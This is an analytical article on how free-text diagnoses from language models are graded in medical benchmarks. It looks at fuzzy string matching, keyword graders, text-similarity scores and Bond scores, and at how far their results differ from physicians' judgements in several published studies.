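Fuzzy matching accepts names whose spellings are similar enough. It is useful for typing errors, plural endings and differences between British and American spelling. A common tool is SequenceMatcher, part of the standard library of the programming language Python. According to the documentation of Python's *difflib*, the module that contains it, SequenceMatcher finds the longest unbroken run of characters that two strings share. It then repeats the search in the text to the left and to the right of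 that run. The similarity ratio is

ratio = 2M / T,

where M is the number of matched characters and T is the total length of both strings. Identical strings have a ratio of 1, and strings with no characters in common have a ratio of 0.

"Hypothyroidism" has 14 letters and "hyperthyroidism" has 15, so their combined length, T, is 29. Their longest shared run is "thyroidism", with 10 letters. They also share "hyp" before it, which brings the number of matching letters, M, to 13 and the ratio 2M/T to 26/29, or about 0.90. A grader with a threshold of 0.8 would accept either diagnosis as a match for the other, although the first means an underactive thyroid gland and the second an overactive one.

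The table gives the results for other pairs, with all names in lower case.

| Answer | Reference diagnosis | Ratio | Result at 0.8 | Same disease? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type 1 diabetes mellitus | type 2 diabetes mellitus | 46/48 = 0.96 | Accepted | No |
| leukaemia | leukemia | 16/17 = 0.94 | Accepted | Yes |
| hypothyroidism | hyperthyroidism | 26/29 = 0.90 | Accepted | No |
| arthritis | arteritis | 16/18 = 0.89 | Accepted | No |
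| eosinophilic granulomatosis with polyangiitis | granulomatosis with polyangiitis | 64/77 = 0.83 | Accepted | No |
| wegener's granulomatosis | granulomatosis with polyangiitis | 28/56 = 0.50 | Rejected | Yes |
| heart attack | myocardial infarction | 6/33 = 0.18 | Rejected | Yes |

Fuzzy matching therefore also misgrades both names from the invented case of the man with nosebleeds.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a set of artificial patient records, uses a threshold of 0.95 when it links diagnoses to a standard catalogue by spelling. With SequenceMatcher's ratio, that threshold would correctly reject "hypothyroidism" for "hyperthyroidism", but it would also reject "leukaemia" for "leukemia" and accept "type 1 diabetes mellitus" for "type 2 diabetes mellitus". The ratio gives every character equal weight, but one digit or a short prefix can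 distinguish two diseases.

A lower threshold accepts more rewordings but also more wrong answers. Python's documentation gives 0.6 as a rule of thumb for a close match, but this is general advice for comparing text. According to the same documentation, the ratio can depend on which string comes first. "Tide" compared with "diet" gives 0.25, and "diet" compared with "tide" gives 0.5. For "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", the ratio is 0.18 in one order and 0.30 in the other, both too low for the order to matter here, but the order could decide the grade for a pair near the threshold.

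Some programs compare the words in the names regardless of order. They need a rule for how many words must match. If one is enough, "acute liver failure" passes for "acute kidney injury" because both contain "acute". If every word must match, the program rejects many rewordings with the same meaning.

Comparing meanings instead of spellings reduces these problems but does not remove them. A language model can convert each name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that names with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. *The Patient Is Always Right?* compared five ways of doing this on 17 pairs of names, and none fully separated everyday synonyms from related but different diseases. In the model the researchers chose, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" were 0.148 apart, while carpal tunnel syndrome and cubital tunnel syndrome, which affect different nerves, were closer,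 at 0.115. Their cut-off of 0.15 accepted both pairs, so they used embeddings only for names they could not find in UMLS.

Singh's loosest rule accepted any pair with a similarity of at least 0.7, or a distance of at most 0.3. With the embeddings in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, this cut-off would accept hypertension (high blood pressure) for hypotension (low blood pressure), because the distance between them is only 0.190. Singh used a different embedding model, so the errors may differ, but some of the 41.8% could well be false acceptances.

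### The *House M.D.* study

The test by Gupta and colleagues on *House M.D.* shows how much can depend on a short matching program. They collected the text for all 176 episodes from a fan wiki and used four language models to turn the episodes into medical cases. Each model then gave one main diagnosis for each case. GPT-4o mini got 29 right (16.48%), Gemini 2.5 Flash 58 (32.95%), GPT-5 mini 65 (36.93%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68 (38.64%).

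The grader first checked whether the reference diagnosis contained the model's answer (the paper's example is "lupus" in "systemic lupus"). If that failed, it compared the names word by word using SequenceMatcher, with a threshold of 0.8. The paper does not specify how many words had to match, or how the grader separated the models' diagnoses from their written reasoning.

To illustrate the fuzzy step, the paper gives "sarcoidosis" and "sarcoid" a similarity of 0.89, which is wrong for the ratio it describes. The names have 11 and 7 letters and share 7, so the ratio is 14/18, or 0.78, which is below the threshold.

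The mistake would not always change the grade. If the model answers "sarcoid" and the reference is "sarcoidosis", the substring step accepts the answer before the fuzzy step runs. If the model answers "sarcoidosis" and the reference is "sarcoid", both steps fail. The program would then reject a correct answer that the paper presents as a successful match.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may miss correct diagnoses with very different wording, but they did not measure how often this happened. If 11 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 108 misses were actually correct, its accuracy would rise from 38.6% to 44.9%. Its accuracy would fall if the grader had accepted wrong answers, such as an overly general diagnosis that appears within the reference text. Since only three cases separate Gemini 2.5 Pro from GPT-5 mini, a few grading errors could reverse their order.

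The grader may also have affected which diseases looked difficult. The models did better on meningitis, myocardial infarction and pulmonary embolism than on systemic lupus erythematosus, sarcoidosis and Erdheim-Chester disease, a very rare blood cancer. Gupta and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the difficulty of the cases, but keyword matching could also have contributed. "Meningitis" is a single word with few alternatives, whereas a model might write "SLE" for systemic lupus erythematosus, and the paper doesn't describe a synonym list that would let the grader accept it. Nobody can tell how much each cause contributed without a second grading of the same answers.

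A larger problem is that each model wrote its own cases, so the four models were not tested on the same ones. A model that summarised an episode badly could leave out the decisive finding and then fail to diagnose the patient. The wiki's account of an episode normally reveals the diagnosis, so a model could also have written a case that hinted at the answer. Part of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore come from how they wrote the cases.

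No clinician checked the cases or the reference diagnoses. Teachers have used the series in medical training, but they worked with the episodes rather than the models' summaries of them.

The episodes may also be in the models' training data, since the wiki is public. One case text describes a 27-year-old man who loses his voice and faints at his own wedding. A model trained on a description of the episode might identify it from the wedding alone. Such contamination would raise measured accuracy and false rejections would lower it, so the reported 16% to 39% could be too high or too low as a measure of how well these models diagnose rare diseases.

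### Where the grader looks

Models often discuss several diseases before they choose one, so a grader's result also depends on which part of the response it checks. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) measured this effect in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, using ZebraMap, a collection of 69,146 rare-disease cases from published reports. Their test used 2,000 cases, eight for each of 250 diseases.

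The researchers trained a small "student" model to imitate the written reasoning of a larger "teacher" model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. The teacher was given the correct diagnosis when it wrote the training examples, and it often wrote "ground truth is" followed by the disease. The student learned to use the phrase too. It was not given the diagnosis during the test, but 33.9% of its responses still contained the phrase, and 89.1% of those responses named a wrong disease. The researchers therefore deleted the phrase from the examples and trained a second student on them.

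In the test, each model had to put its final diagnosis inside an answer tag, a pair of markers that a program can find. The researchers counted how often the name of the right disease appeared anywhere in the response, and how often the tag contained that name or a synonym.

| Model | Right disease named anywhere | Right disease in the answer tag |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25.3% | 15.5% |
| Student, original examples | 25.5% | 17.2% |
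| Student, phrase deleted | 25.5% | 19.6% |

Searching whole responses would have shown no difference between the models. It would also have credited the teacher with nearly 200 more cases than it got right in its final answers. Singh and colleagues never use this looser count to measure accuracy, because it also gives credit for diseases mentioned in a response but rejected.

Missing tags explain little of the teacher's 9.8-point difference. About 4% of its responses had no proper tag, and searching the text after the reasoning in those responses raised its accuracy only to 16.3%. In most of the remaining cases, the teacher's response mentioned the right disease but gave another as its final answer.

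Singh and colleagues also tested stricter and looser matching inside the tag by varying the minimum number of characters a matching fragment needed. At the loosest settings, the second student was 2.2 points more accurate than the teacher. Its lead was between 2.55 and 2.85 points with a minimum of five to seven characters, and 4.0 points under the default rule. The student led at every setting, but its lead almost doubled between the loosest settings and the default rule.

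The appendix describes this result inconsistently. Its text attributes the student's larger lead to more lenient matching, but its figures show the lead growing as matching becomes stricter. It also defines the default rule first as a substring match in either direction and elsewhere as an exact or synonym match. The explanation that loose matching raised all scores equally cannot be complete, because equal increases would leave the lead unchanged. The teacher must have gained 1.8 points more than the student from the loosest rule.

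The same results are a limited check on whether synonym lists put rarer diseases at a disadvantage. If they did, the teacher's accuracy should be clearly lower on diseases with few published cases. Accuracy was 14.8% on the quarter of diseases with the fewest training cases and 17.7% on the quarter with the most, and Singh and colleagues found no significant trend. Any disadvantage was probably small here, although every disease in the test had at least one training case.

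The low accuracies are weak evidence about stronger models, because the models tested were small. A program that found the most similarly worded training case and copied its diagnosis got 39.4% right, about twice the best student's score. Cases of the same rare disease often share distinctive terms, such as gene names. The program also had an advantage in grading because it copied diagnoses from the dataset's own list, so it could not lose credit for rewording them.

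### Why researchers still use keyword matching

Keyword matching costs almost nothing, even for millions of answers. Anthropic's guidance describes grading by code as the fastest and most reliable method, but one that lacks nuance for complex judgements. "Reliable" here means that a program always gives the same grade to the same answer, whereas clinicians may disagree and a language model's grades may change when its developer updates it.

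Anyone with the program and the answers can also see why an answer failed. If the cause is a missing synonym, researchers can add it and regrade every model within minutes. The error in the sarcoidosis example is easy to find because the paper gives its formula and threshold, whereas a clinician's unexplained judgement would be much harder to check.

Keyword grading can also measure a change in accuracy well even when it gets the level of accuracy wrong. *VeriSim* compared patients who described their symptoms clearly with patients who were forgetful, anxious or otherwise hard to interview. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy with clear patients ranged from 79.1% to 86.8% depending on the matching rule, but under every rule it fell by 14.9 to 15.3 points with difficult patients. The reference diagnoses were of the same kind for both groups of patients, so most of the grading errors cancelled out. The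 errors may not cancel when unfamiliar cases have longer or less standard disease names than familiar ones, as they do in Singh's two groups of cases.

Researchers can fix several of these faults easily. An answer tag keeps the grader from crediting diseases that the model only considered. Synonym lists handle common alternative names, and whole-word matching stops "ALS" from matching part of "also". The remaining errors are harder to fix with rules and can be common. In *ClinicalBench*, for example, the grader wrongly rejected 97 of 240 answers and wrongly accepted 13.

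Some researchers have therefore given up string matching for free-text diagnoses. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 as the grader instead. *VeriSim* combines the two approaches by first checking answers with a program that uses codes and synonyms, then passing only the unresolved ones to a language model.

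## How far do keyword grades depart from physicians' grades?

Measuring the difference directly would require a keyword program and physicians to grade the same free-text diagnoses. As of December 2026, no study appears to have done this, because researchers usually choose one method and report only its results. *EarlyDx*, for example, did not use string matching. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, two researchers applied a synonym rule by hand without knowing which model had written each answer. Their kappa was 0.950, so people can apply such a rule consistently, but a program with the same synonyms might give different grades.

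The closest evidence comes from other medical tasks. The most detailed comparison with a physician is in *ClinicalBench*.

### One physician and a keyword grader on 240 answers

*ClinicalBench* has 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients, such as which medicines changed between two admissions. Alex Stinard, the emergency physician who wrote it, had built a retrieval system that picks relevant facts out of a patient's notes, and used the test to measure how much those facts help a language model. For the comparison of graders, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 120 of the questions twice, once with the retrieved facts and once without. Stinard graded all 240 answers as correct, partly correct or wrong, without labels showing which had used retrieval.

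The keyword grader agreed with Stinard on 130 answers (54.2%). It rejected 97 that Stinard accepted and accepted 13 that Stinard rejected. Cohen's kappa was 0.18.

These counts fit the other published results only if partly correct answers count as correct. On that basis, Stinard accepted about 164 answers, including 108 rated fully correct, and the keyword grader accepted 79. Much of the difference between the two graders therefore comes from answers that Stinard rated partly correct.

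The results varied widely by question type. "Conditional" questions concern something that depends on a circumstance, such as antibiotics to start if the patient has a fever. "Historical" questions concern past conditions.

| Question type | Retrieved facts | Questions | Accepted by keyword | Physician: fully correct | Physician: at least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | No | 10 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
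| Family history | Yes | 10 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Conditional | No | 10 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Historical | Yes | 15 | 46.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Change | Yes | 15 | 100% | 0% | 46.7% |
| All nine types | No | 120 | 10.8% | 27.5% | 52.5% |
| All nine types | Yes | 120 | 55.0% | 62.5% | 84.2% |

According to the keyword grades, retrieval raised accuracy on family history from 0% to 50%, but Stinard found 90% of the answers at least partly correct both with and without retrieval. Without the patient's notes, Claude often gave a cautious answer that a physician would consider reasonable but that contained none of the expected keywords.

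On the "change" questions, the keyword grader was instead too lenient. It accepted all 15 answers that used retrieval because they named medicines from the reference and contained a word such as "added" or "discontinued". It did not check whether the patient's medicines had changed in that way. Stinard rated seven of the 15 partly correct and none fully correct.

The 120 questions also have a different mix of types from the full test. Questions about negation, such as whether the notes rule out a disease, make up more than a quarter of the full test but only 5 of the 120. The keyword grader agreed with Stinard most often on that type, at 70%, though that figure comes from only ten answers. Weighting each type by its share of the full test raises overall agreement only to about 58%.

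### Why the grader made these errors

The keyword grader in *ClinicalBench* is simpler than most programs that match disease names. For uncertainty, family history and conditional questions, it ignores the reference answer and accepts any answer that contains a word from a fixed list. The list for conditional questions includes "if", "pending" and "depending". For questions about current problems, it checks for words such as "current" or "active", so an answer stating that a disease was not found in current records passes even when the reference describes the disease as active.

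One system in the test used no language model and answered more than 98% of the questions with the message "No relevant knowledge graph edges found". The keyword grader marked 99.1% of its answers to negation questions correct because the message begins with "No". The system scored 27.2% overall, higher than the 21.8% for Claude without retrieval.

Stinard had already changed the grader because it often accepted refusals such as "insufficient information in the notes", which contained words on its lists. The new version rejects an answer that gives no decision, unless it also contains a claim about the patient. This cut Claude's score without retrieval from about 50% to 21.8%, but its score with retrieval fell only from about 76% to 68.5%. The new rule therefore raised the measured benefit of retrieval from about 26 points to 47.

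Unlike in *VeriSim*, the keyword errors did not cancel out between the two conditions. With retrieval, Claude's answers often repeated the question's wording, for example by starting with "Current state:", which made a match more likely. On the 120 questions Stinard graded, retrieval raised the keyword score by 44 points, but the share of fully correct answers by only 35 and the share of at least partly correct answers by only 32.

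A software fault had a similar effect. One small model, MedGemma 1.5, sometimes wrote the same answer twice in a single response, which gave it two chances to include an expected word. Stinard estimates that this raised its score by 2 to 5 points before the fault was corrected and the model was run again.

### Faulty reference answers

Stinard also checked the reference answers and rated only 44% of them fully correct. A program had produced these answers by extracting facts from the hospital notes, and a physician had corrected only 54 of the 400 before the test. Most often, the program misread medical phrasing. Doctors write "history of heart failure" for a chronic condition that the patient still has, but the program recorded the heart failure as resolved. It also treated advice to call the hospital about a fever as a clinical finding. In eight questions, it assigned a relative's disease,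 such as lung cancer, to the patient.

All the audited references for "change" questions were faulty. The program had compared medicines given during a hospital stay, such as heparin injections, with those prescribed at discharge. The retrieval system also relied on automatic extraction from the notes, so it may have made the same mistake. This would explain how 15 answers could all match the references without any being fully correct.

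*ClinicalBench* attributes 63% of the keyword grader's false rejections and 85% of its false acceptances to faulty references.

| Reference answer | Answers graded | Agreed with physician | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 106 | 68 (64%) | 36 (34%) | 2 (2%) |
| Faulty | 134 | 62 (46%) | 61 (46%) | 11 (8%) |

Of the keyword grader's 97 false rejections, 61 involved a faulty reference, but most of the answers had faulty references. Even when the reference was sound, the grader wrongly rejected about a third of the answers. At that rate, it would have wrongly rejected about 46 of the 134 answers with faulty references. Faulty references may therefore have caused only about 15 of the false rejections, although the answers with sound and faulty references came from different mixes of questions.

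The claim is complicated by the fact that 43 of the false rejections were on the three types of question for which the grader never reads the reference. A faulty extraction could still have caused some of these by putting a question in the wrong category. For example, the program classified "edema, likely due to noncompliance" as doubt about whether the patient had oedema (swelling), when the doctor doubted only the cause. If the grader then looks for a word such as "possible", it rejects an answer that correctly says the patient has oedema.

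### The physicians also disagreed

All the comparisons so far between keyword grades and a physician's grades rely on Stinard, who designed the test, built the retrieval system and founded a company that is exploring its use. The answers carried no labels, but those written with retrieval were more structured, so Stinard may have recognised them, which could have favoured the retrieval system. But Stinard accepted more answers than the keyword grader did, and the difference was larger for answers written without retrieval (42 points) than for those written with it (29 points).

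Two physicians from outside the project, Cindy Hird and Shaheera Nadeem, graded 100 of the answers, as did Stinard. Hird has more than 20 years' experience and Nadeem was still in specialist training.

| Physician | Answers rated fully correct | Gain from retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 46 of 100 | 36 points |
| Hird | 39 of 100 | 30 points |
| Nadeem | 65 of 100 | 2 points |

The kappa between Hird and Nadeem was 0.36, and Stinard's kappa with each of them was between 0.43 and 0.49. Nadeem rarely used the "partly correct" grade and often gave full credit where the others gave partial credit. Since physicians disagree this much, even a very good keyword grader could not match all of them. The keyword grader's kappa of 0.18 is still lower than all of these, although it was calculated with partial credit counted as correct, unlike the physicians' kappas.

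The outside physicians rated 61% to 64% of the reference answers faulty, slightly more than the 56% in Stinard's audit.

These results are weak evidence of how often a keyword grader misjudges a diagnosis, because a program that compares disease names reads the reference and does not look for words such as "if" or "possible". The faults in the references are more relevant, because some tests of diagnosis also extract their reference diagnoses automatically from hospital notes. If the extraction program attributes a mother's breast cancer to the patient, any grader that relies on the reference will reject the correct diagnosis.

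### Finding the diagnosis in a report

A program may have to find diagnoses in a longer text before it can compare them. This was the case in *RAG-TRACE* (Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini, 2026), where language models wrote reports on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 1,083 patients. Each report could assert one or more of five broad diagnoses, such as myocardial infarction or hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle).

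The original plan was to search each sentence for a list of phrases that signal a diagnosis. In a check of 15 ordinary diagnostic sentences, the list matched only three. It also missed 846 of the 1,360 diagnostic sentences in one set of GPT-4.1-mini reports. Irankhah and colleagues therefore wrote another rule, which counted the diagnosis label that the model had saved with each sentence unless the sentence denied that diagnosis.

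They compared the two rules using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the rule's detections that are right, and recall is the share of all true cases that it detects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A rule that made no false detections but found only 28% of the diagnoses would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.28, for an F1 of about 0.44. The "micro" version adds up the detections and misses for all the diagnoses before calculating the score, so common diagnoses count for more than rare ones.

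The phrase list had a micro-F1 of 0.435, and the rule that used labels had 0.932. Both were scored against the judgments of two language models rather than physicians. The two models judged 1,000 sentences and agreed on 862, and Irankhah and colleagues left out the other 138. Those were probably the harder sentences, so both rules might have scored lower on the full set. In six cases, the label rule wrongly credited a report with hypertrophy because the model had attached that label to a sentence about hypertension.

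The researchers counted the reports that asserted a diagnosis missing from the patient's expert-checked labels. The phrase list found such an error in 7.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's reports, compared with 19.8% under the label rule. The phrase list made the model look better because it failed to find some of the diagnoses in the reports, so it could not count those that were wrong.

As in *VeriSim*, the choice of rule affected the measured error rate much more than the change in that rate. Adding retrieved diagnostic criteria raised the error rate by 2.6 points under the phrase list and by 3.2 under the label rule.

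### Scores for text similarity

Some researchers score how similar an answer is to the reference instead of marking it right or wrong. Many of these scores were developed for machine translation and summaries. BLEU measures how many of the answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer, and METEOR also allows for some synonyms and differences in word form.

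Like keyword matching, these scores can be high for different diseases with similar names and low for two names of the same disease.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding that also reflects the surrounding text. BERTScore then matches each word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference, and vice versa. Precision is the average similarity for the answer's words, recall is the average for the reference's words, and F1 combines the two. Unlike the F1 in *RAG-TRACE*, this one is calculated without anyone deciding whether an answer is right, so a BERTScore F1 of 0.76 does not mean that 76% of the diagnoses are correct.

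*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with the judgement of three specialist physicians. Seven language models answered 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases. The physicians rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and agreed well with one another. They rated GPT-4's answers highest, so the researchers used those as references and scored the other 150 answers against them.

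Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same answers agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no consistent relationship between them. The correlation with the physicians' ratings was 0.24 for METEOR, 0.33 for ROUGE, 0.36 for BLEU and 0.41 for BERTScore.

The scores also ranked the models differently. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 had nearly the same ROUGE score (0.22 and 0.23), but the physicians rated Phi-4 clearly higher (3.53 against 2.93). These were long answers to patients' questions, and two good explanations can use very different words. A short diagnosis leaves less room for variation, but a single wrong word can make it a different diagnosis.

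### BERTScore and skin diseases

In *Mind the Rarities*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested BERTScore on diagnoses themselves. They collected 6,354 cases of mostly rare skin conditions from published reports. For 50 of these cases, three dermatologists rated how similar a model's diagnosis was to the reference diagnosis on a seven-point scale. BERTScore had practically no correlation with their ratings (−0.01).

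In another task, the dermatologists chose which of two diseases was more similar to a third. BERTScore's scores matched their choice 52.7% of the time, barely more often than chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that a general language model lacks the medical knowledge to separate diseases that appear in similar contexts, such as psoriasis and eczema.

Embeddings from DermLIP, a model trained on more than a million skin images with descriptions, did better. They matched the dermatologists' choices 78.0% of the time, and their correlation with the dermatologists' similarity ratings was 0.35. Liu and colleagues call this correlation strong, but Zhao and colleagues would class anything below 0.40 as weak. Because there were only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

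The dermatologists rated similarity rather than correctness, and a wrong diagnosis can be very similar to the right one. Even a score that matched their ratings perfectly would need a cut-off to produce an accuracy figure. Liu and colleagues instead used an LLM judge to measure the accuracy of the final diagnosis.

### Can GPT-4o diagnose from the first fifth of a case?

*CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) used BERTScore to measure how well models diagnose 3,562 unusual cases from a medical journal. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had the highest free-text score, 76.4 out of 100, and scored 67.7 when it read only the first 20% of each case. The researchers report that it kept 88% of its performance and suggest that language models could help with early diagnosis.

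The 88% is not very informative, because wrong diagnoses in the same study also scored far above zero. For the multiple-choice version of the test, the researchers took three wrong options for each case from the standard ICD list of diagnoses and calculated the BERTScore between each option and the right diagnosis. The averages were 69.5, 68.6 and 68.0, all slightly higher than GPT-4o's score on the first fifth of the case.

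GPT-4o's answers may still have included many correct diagnoses. The researchers had chosen wrong options that were close in meaning to the right one, and GPT-4o's own wrong answers may have been less similar. Suppose correct answers scored 90 on average and wrong ones 60. GPT-4o's scores would then correspond to an accuracy of 55% on the full case and 26% on the first fifth. It would have kept 88% of its BERTScore but less than half its accuracy. We can't tell from the averages whether this happened, because many other combinations would produce the same scores.

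The same problem affects the comparison between models. Nine of the 13 models scored below 68.0 on the full cases, so a program that always gave one of the study's wrong options would have beaten them while getting every case wrong. One of the nine was Meditron-70B, a medical model that chose the right option in 85.6% of the multiple-choice questions but scored only 59.8 in free text. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were almost equal in multiple choice (80.1% and 81.0%) but 16 points apart in free text. Differences in the length or format of their answers could explain much of that gap.

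The multiple-choice results are better evidence that GPT-4o could use the early part of a case. Its accuracy was 76.8% with the first fifth of the case and 87.9% with the full case. If it picked at random from the four options whenever it could not identify the correct answer, it identified 69% of the answers from the first fifth and 84% from the full case.

The answer options may have helped GPT-4o, however. The right answer used the wording of a case report, while the wrong ones were catalogue entries, some with additions such as "unspecified" or "right eye". A model might pick the right answer by its style without understanding the patient's illness. Physicians could settle the matter by grading GPT-4o's free-text diagnoses for a few hundred cases, each based on the first fifth of the case.

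## How close must an answer be to count as correct?

Even a grader who understands medical language perfectly needs a rule for how closely an answer must match the reference diagnosis. Suppose the reference is "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*". Infective endocarditis is an infection of the heart's inner lining, usually on a valve, and *Staphylococcus aureus* is one of several bacteria that cause it. The answer "infective endocarditis" is true but leaves out the bacterium. Whether the omission matters depends on the purpose of the test.

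The table grades five answers under three rules. An answer is correct under "same disease" if it names infective endocarditis, under "same treatment" if a doctor who believed it would choose the right treatment, and under "exact cause" if it names both the disease and the bacterium.

| Answer | Same disease | Same treatment | Exact cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Staphylococcus aureus* endocarditis | Correct | Correct | Correct |
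| Staphylococcal endocarditis | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Infective endocarditis | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Infective endocarditis due to viridans streptococci | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infection | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that gave these answers for five patients with this reference diagnosis would have an accuracy of 80%, 40% or 20%, depending on the rule.

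Some of these grades are debatable. "Staphylococcal endocarditis" passes the treatment rule because doctors choose a drug for any staphylococcus mainly by which antibiotics it resists. "Infective endocarditis" fails because it doesn't name the bacterium to treat. A grader thinking of the patient's first day in hospital might still accept it, because the antibiotics that doctors start before the laboratory results arrive usually cover *Staphylococcus aureus*.

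The fourth answer gets the same grades as the third, although it adds a false statement. Penicillin often cures an infection with viridans streptococci, which normally live in the mouth, but most strains of *Staphylococcus aureus* resist it. The last answer fails every rule, even though it names the right bacterium and would probably lead to the right drug. But the patient might get two weeks of treatment instead of six, and doctors might not examine the heart valve.

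### Rules in published tests

Researchers have used strict, lenient and intermediate rules for deciding whether an answer is close enough. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) accepts only an exact match, so it marks both broader disease names and narrower subtypes as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate how useful the answers are, because naming the right family of diseases can be enough to get a patient to a specialist centre or a genetic test.

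*Performance evaluation of large language models* (2026), a study of emergency patients, gives two points for a correct main diagnosis. It gives one point both to an answer that is nearly correct, if the difference would not have changed the treatment, and to an answer that suggests several main diagnoses when only one is right. Ito and colleagues' rule for accepting "pneumonia" for a flare-up of chronic lung disease was also based partly on treatment.

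A third approach uses a disease catalogue to decide whether an answer is correct. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compares language models with Exomiser, a specialist program for diagnosing genetic diseases. The paper grades answers using Mondo, a catalogue that arranges diseases from general to specific. An answer is correct if it matches the reference diagnosis or is slightly more general, so "geleophysic dysplasia" is accepted when the reference diagnosis is "geleophysic dysplasia 2". Even with this allowance, the language models were less accurate than Exomiser.

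However, the distance between two diagnoses in a catalogue is a poor guide to how much the difference matters medically. Moving up one level may remove only a subtype number, or it may remove the name of the bacterium that determines the treatment.

### The Bond score

Physicians who grade lists of diagnoses often use a scale instead of a single cut-off. Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) introduced one in *Differential Diagnosis Generators* to compare four diagnosis programs that predate language models. They ran 20 test cases through each program and gave five points when its list contained the exact diagnosis. The two best programs, Isabel and DXplain, both averaged 3.45.

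Zahir Kanjee and colleagues adapted the scale in 2023 to test GPT-4, and several later studies have used their version. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) defines the scale's levels as follows.

| Bond score | Best match in the list |
|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis |
| 4 | A diagnosis that is very close but not exact |
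| 3 | A closely related diagnosis that might have helped |
| 2 | A related diagnosis that was unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing close to the actual diagnosis |

There is no score of 1. Microsoft's test of sequential diagnosis also has a five-point rubric, though a language model applies it.

The score depends only on the best entry in the list, regardless of its position or the wrong diagnoses around it. Buckley, Crowe and colleagues give an example in which the reference diagnosis was neurosyphilis, an infection of the nervous system. GPT-4 listed twelve conditions, with "syphilis" in tenth place, and the list scored 5. A list from Meta's Llama 3.1 for the same patient left syphilis out and scored 2.

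The example also shows that graders can read "the actual diagnosis" generously. Neurosyphilis usually needs many days of intravenous penicillin, whereas a single injection can cure early syphilis, so "syphilis" might fail a same-treatment rule. In another case, "Langerhans cell histiocytosis" scored 5 when the reference diagnosis was that disease "of the lung and liver". By this standard, "infective endocarditis" in the example above could score 4 or 5, and the written levels do not specify which.

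### From 52% to 98% with the same answers

Researchers have to decide which Bond scores count as correct before they can calculate an accuracy. That choice has a large effect on accuracy in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science* by a group mainly from Harvard and Stanford. The group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, on 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians independently scored each list of diagnoses and discussed the cases on which they differed.

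| What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right diagnosis in first place | 52% |
| The right diagnosis anywhere in the list (score 5) | 78.3% |
| A right, very close or potentially helpful diagnosis anywhere in the list (score 3 to 5) | 97.9% |

All three figures describe the same lists. On the strictest count o1-preview missed about half the cases, and on the loosest it missed three.

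The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) presents the following case as an example of a correct diagnosis. The patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. o1-preview gave anthrax of the skin as the most likely diagnosis and put the right infection third, and its list scored 5.

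The rule for counting an answer as correct also limits how large a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar cases can appear. Brodeur and colleagues compared conferences from before and after o1-preview's training cutoff and found the right diagnosis in the model's lists for 87 of 109 earlier cases (79.8%) and 25 of 34 later ones (73.5%). The difference of 6.3 points was not statistically significant, but with only 34 later cases its 95% margin of error is about 17 points, so the test could have missed a substantial loss. Under the loosest rule, the model failed only three cases, so the loss could not have exceeded 9 points even if all three were later ones.

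### The comparison with physicians

The conferences were one of six experiments in the *Science* study. In four others, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with doctors' results from earlier publications:

- On 20 virtual patients, two physicians scored how well the model explained its reasoning. It got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, and attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) had got full marks on 28 of 80.
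- On five cases about managing a patient's care, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources.
- On six diagnostic cases that have never been public, its median was 97% and the physicians' was 74%, a difference that was not quite significant.
- On five primary-care cases, it estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test, and its estimates varied much less than those of 553 clinicians.

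The sixth experiment is the most informative because the models and the doctors diagnosed the same patients, and the graders did not know who had written each diagnosis. It used the records of 76 patients admitted through the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The o1 model, GPT-4o and two attending physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis for three points in the patient's care: a nurse's first assessment, an emergency doctor's examination, and admission to a ward or intensive care.

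According to the preprint, two other physicians read each patient's whole record, including later visits, agreed on the final diagnosis, and then graded the lists. To hide whether a human or a machine had written each response, the researchers reduced it to a plain list of at most five diseases and had a language model spell out the abbreviations. An emergency physician compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found one error. One grader could not tell human from machine in 84% of cases, and the other could not in 94%.

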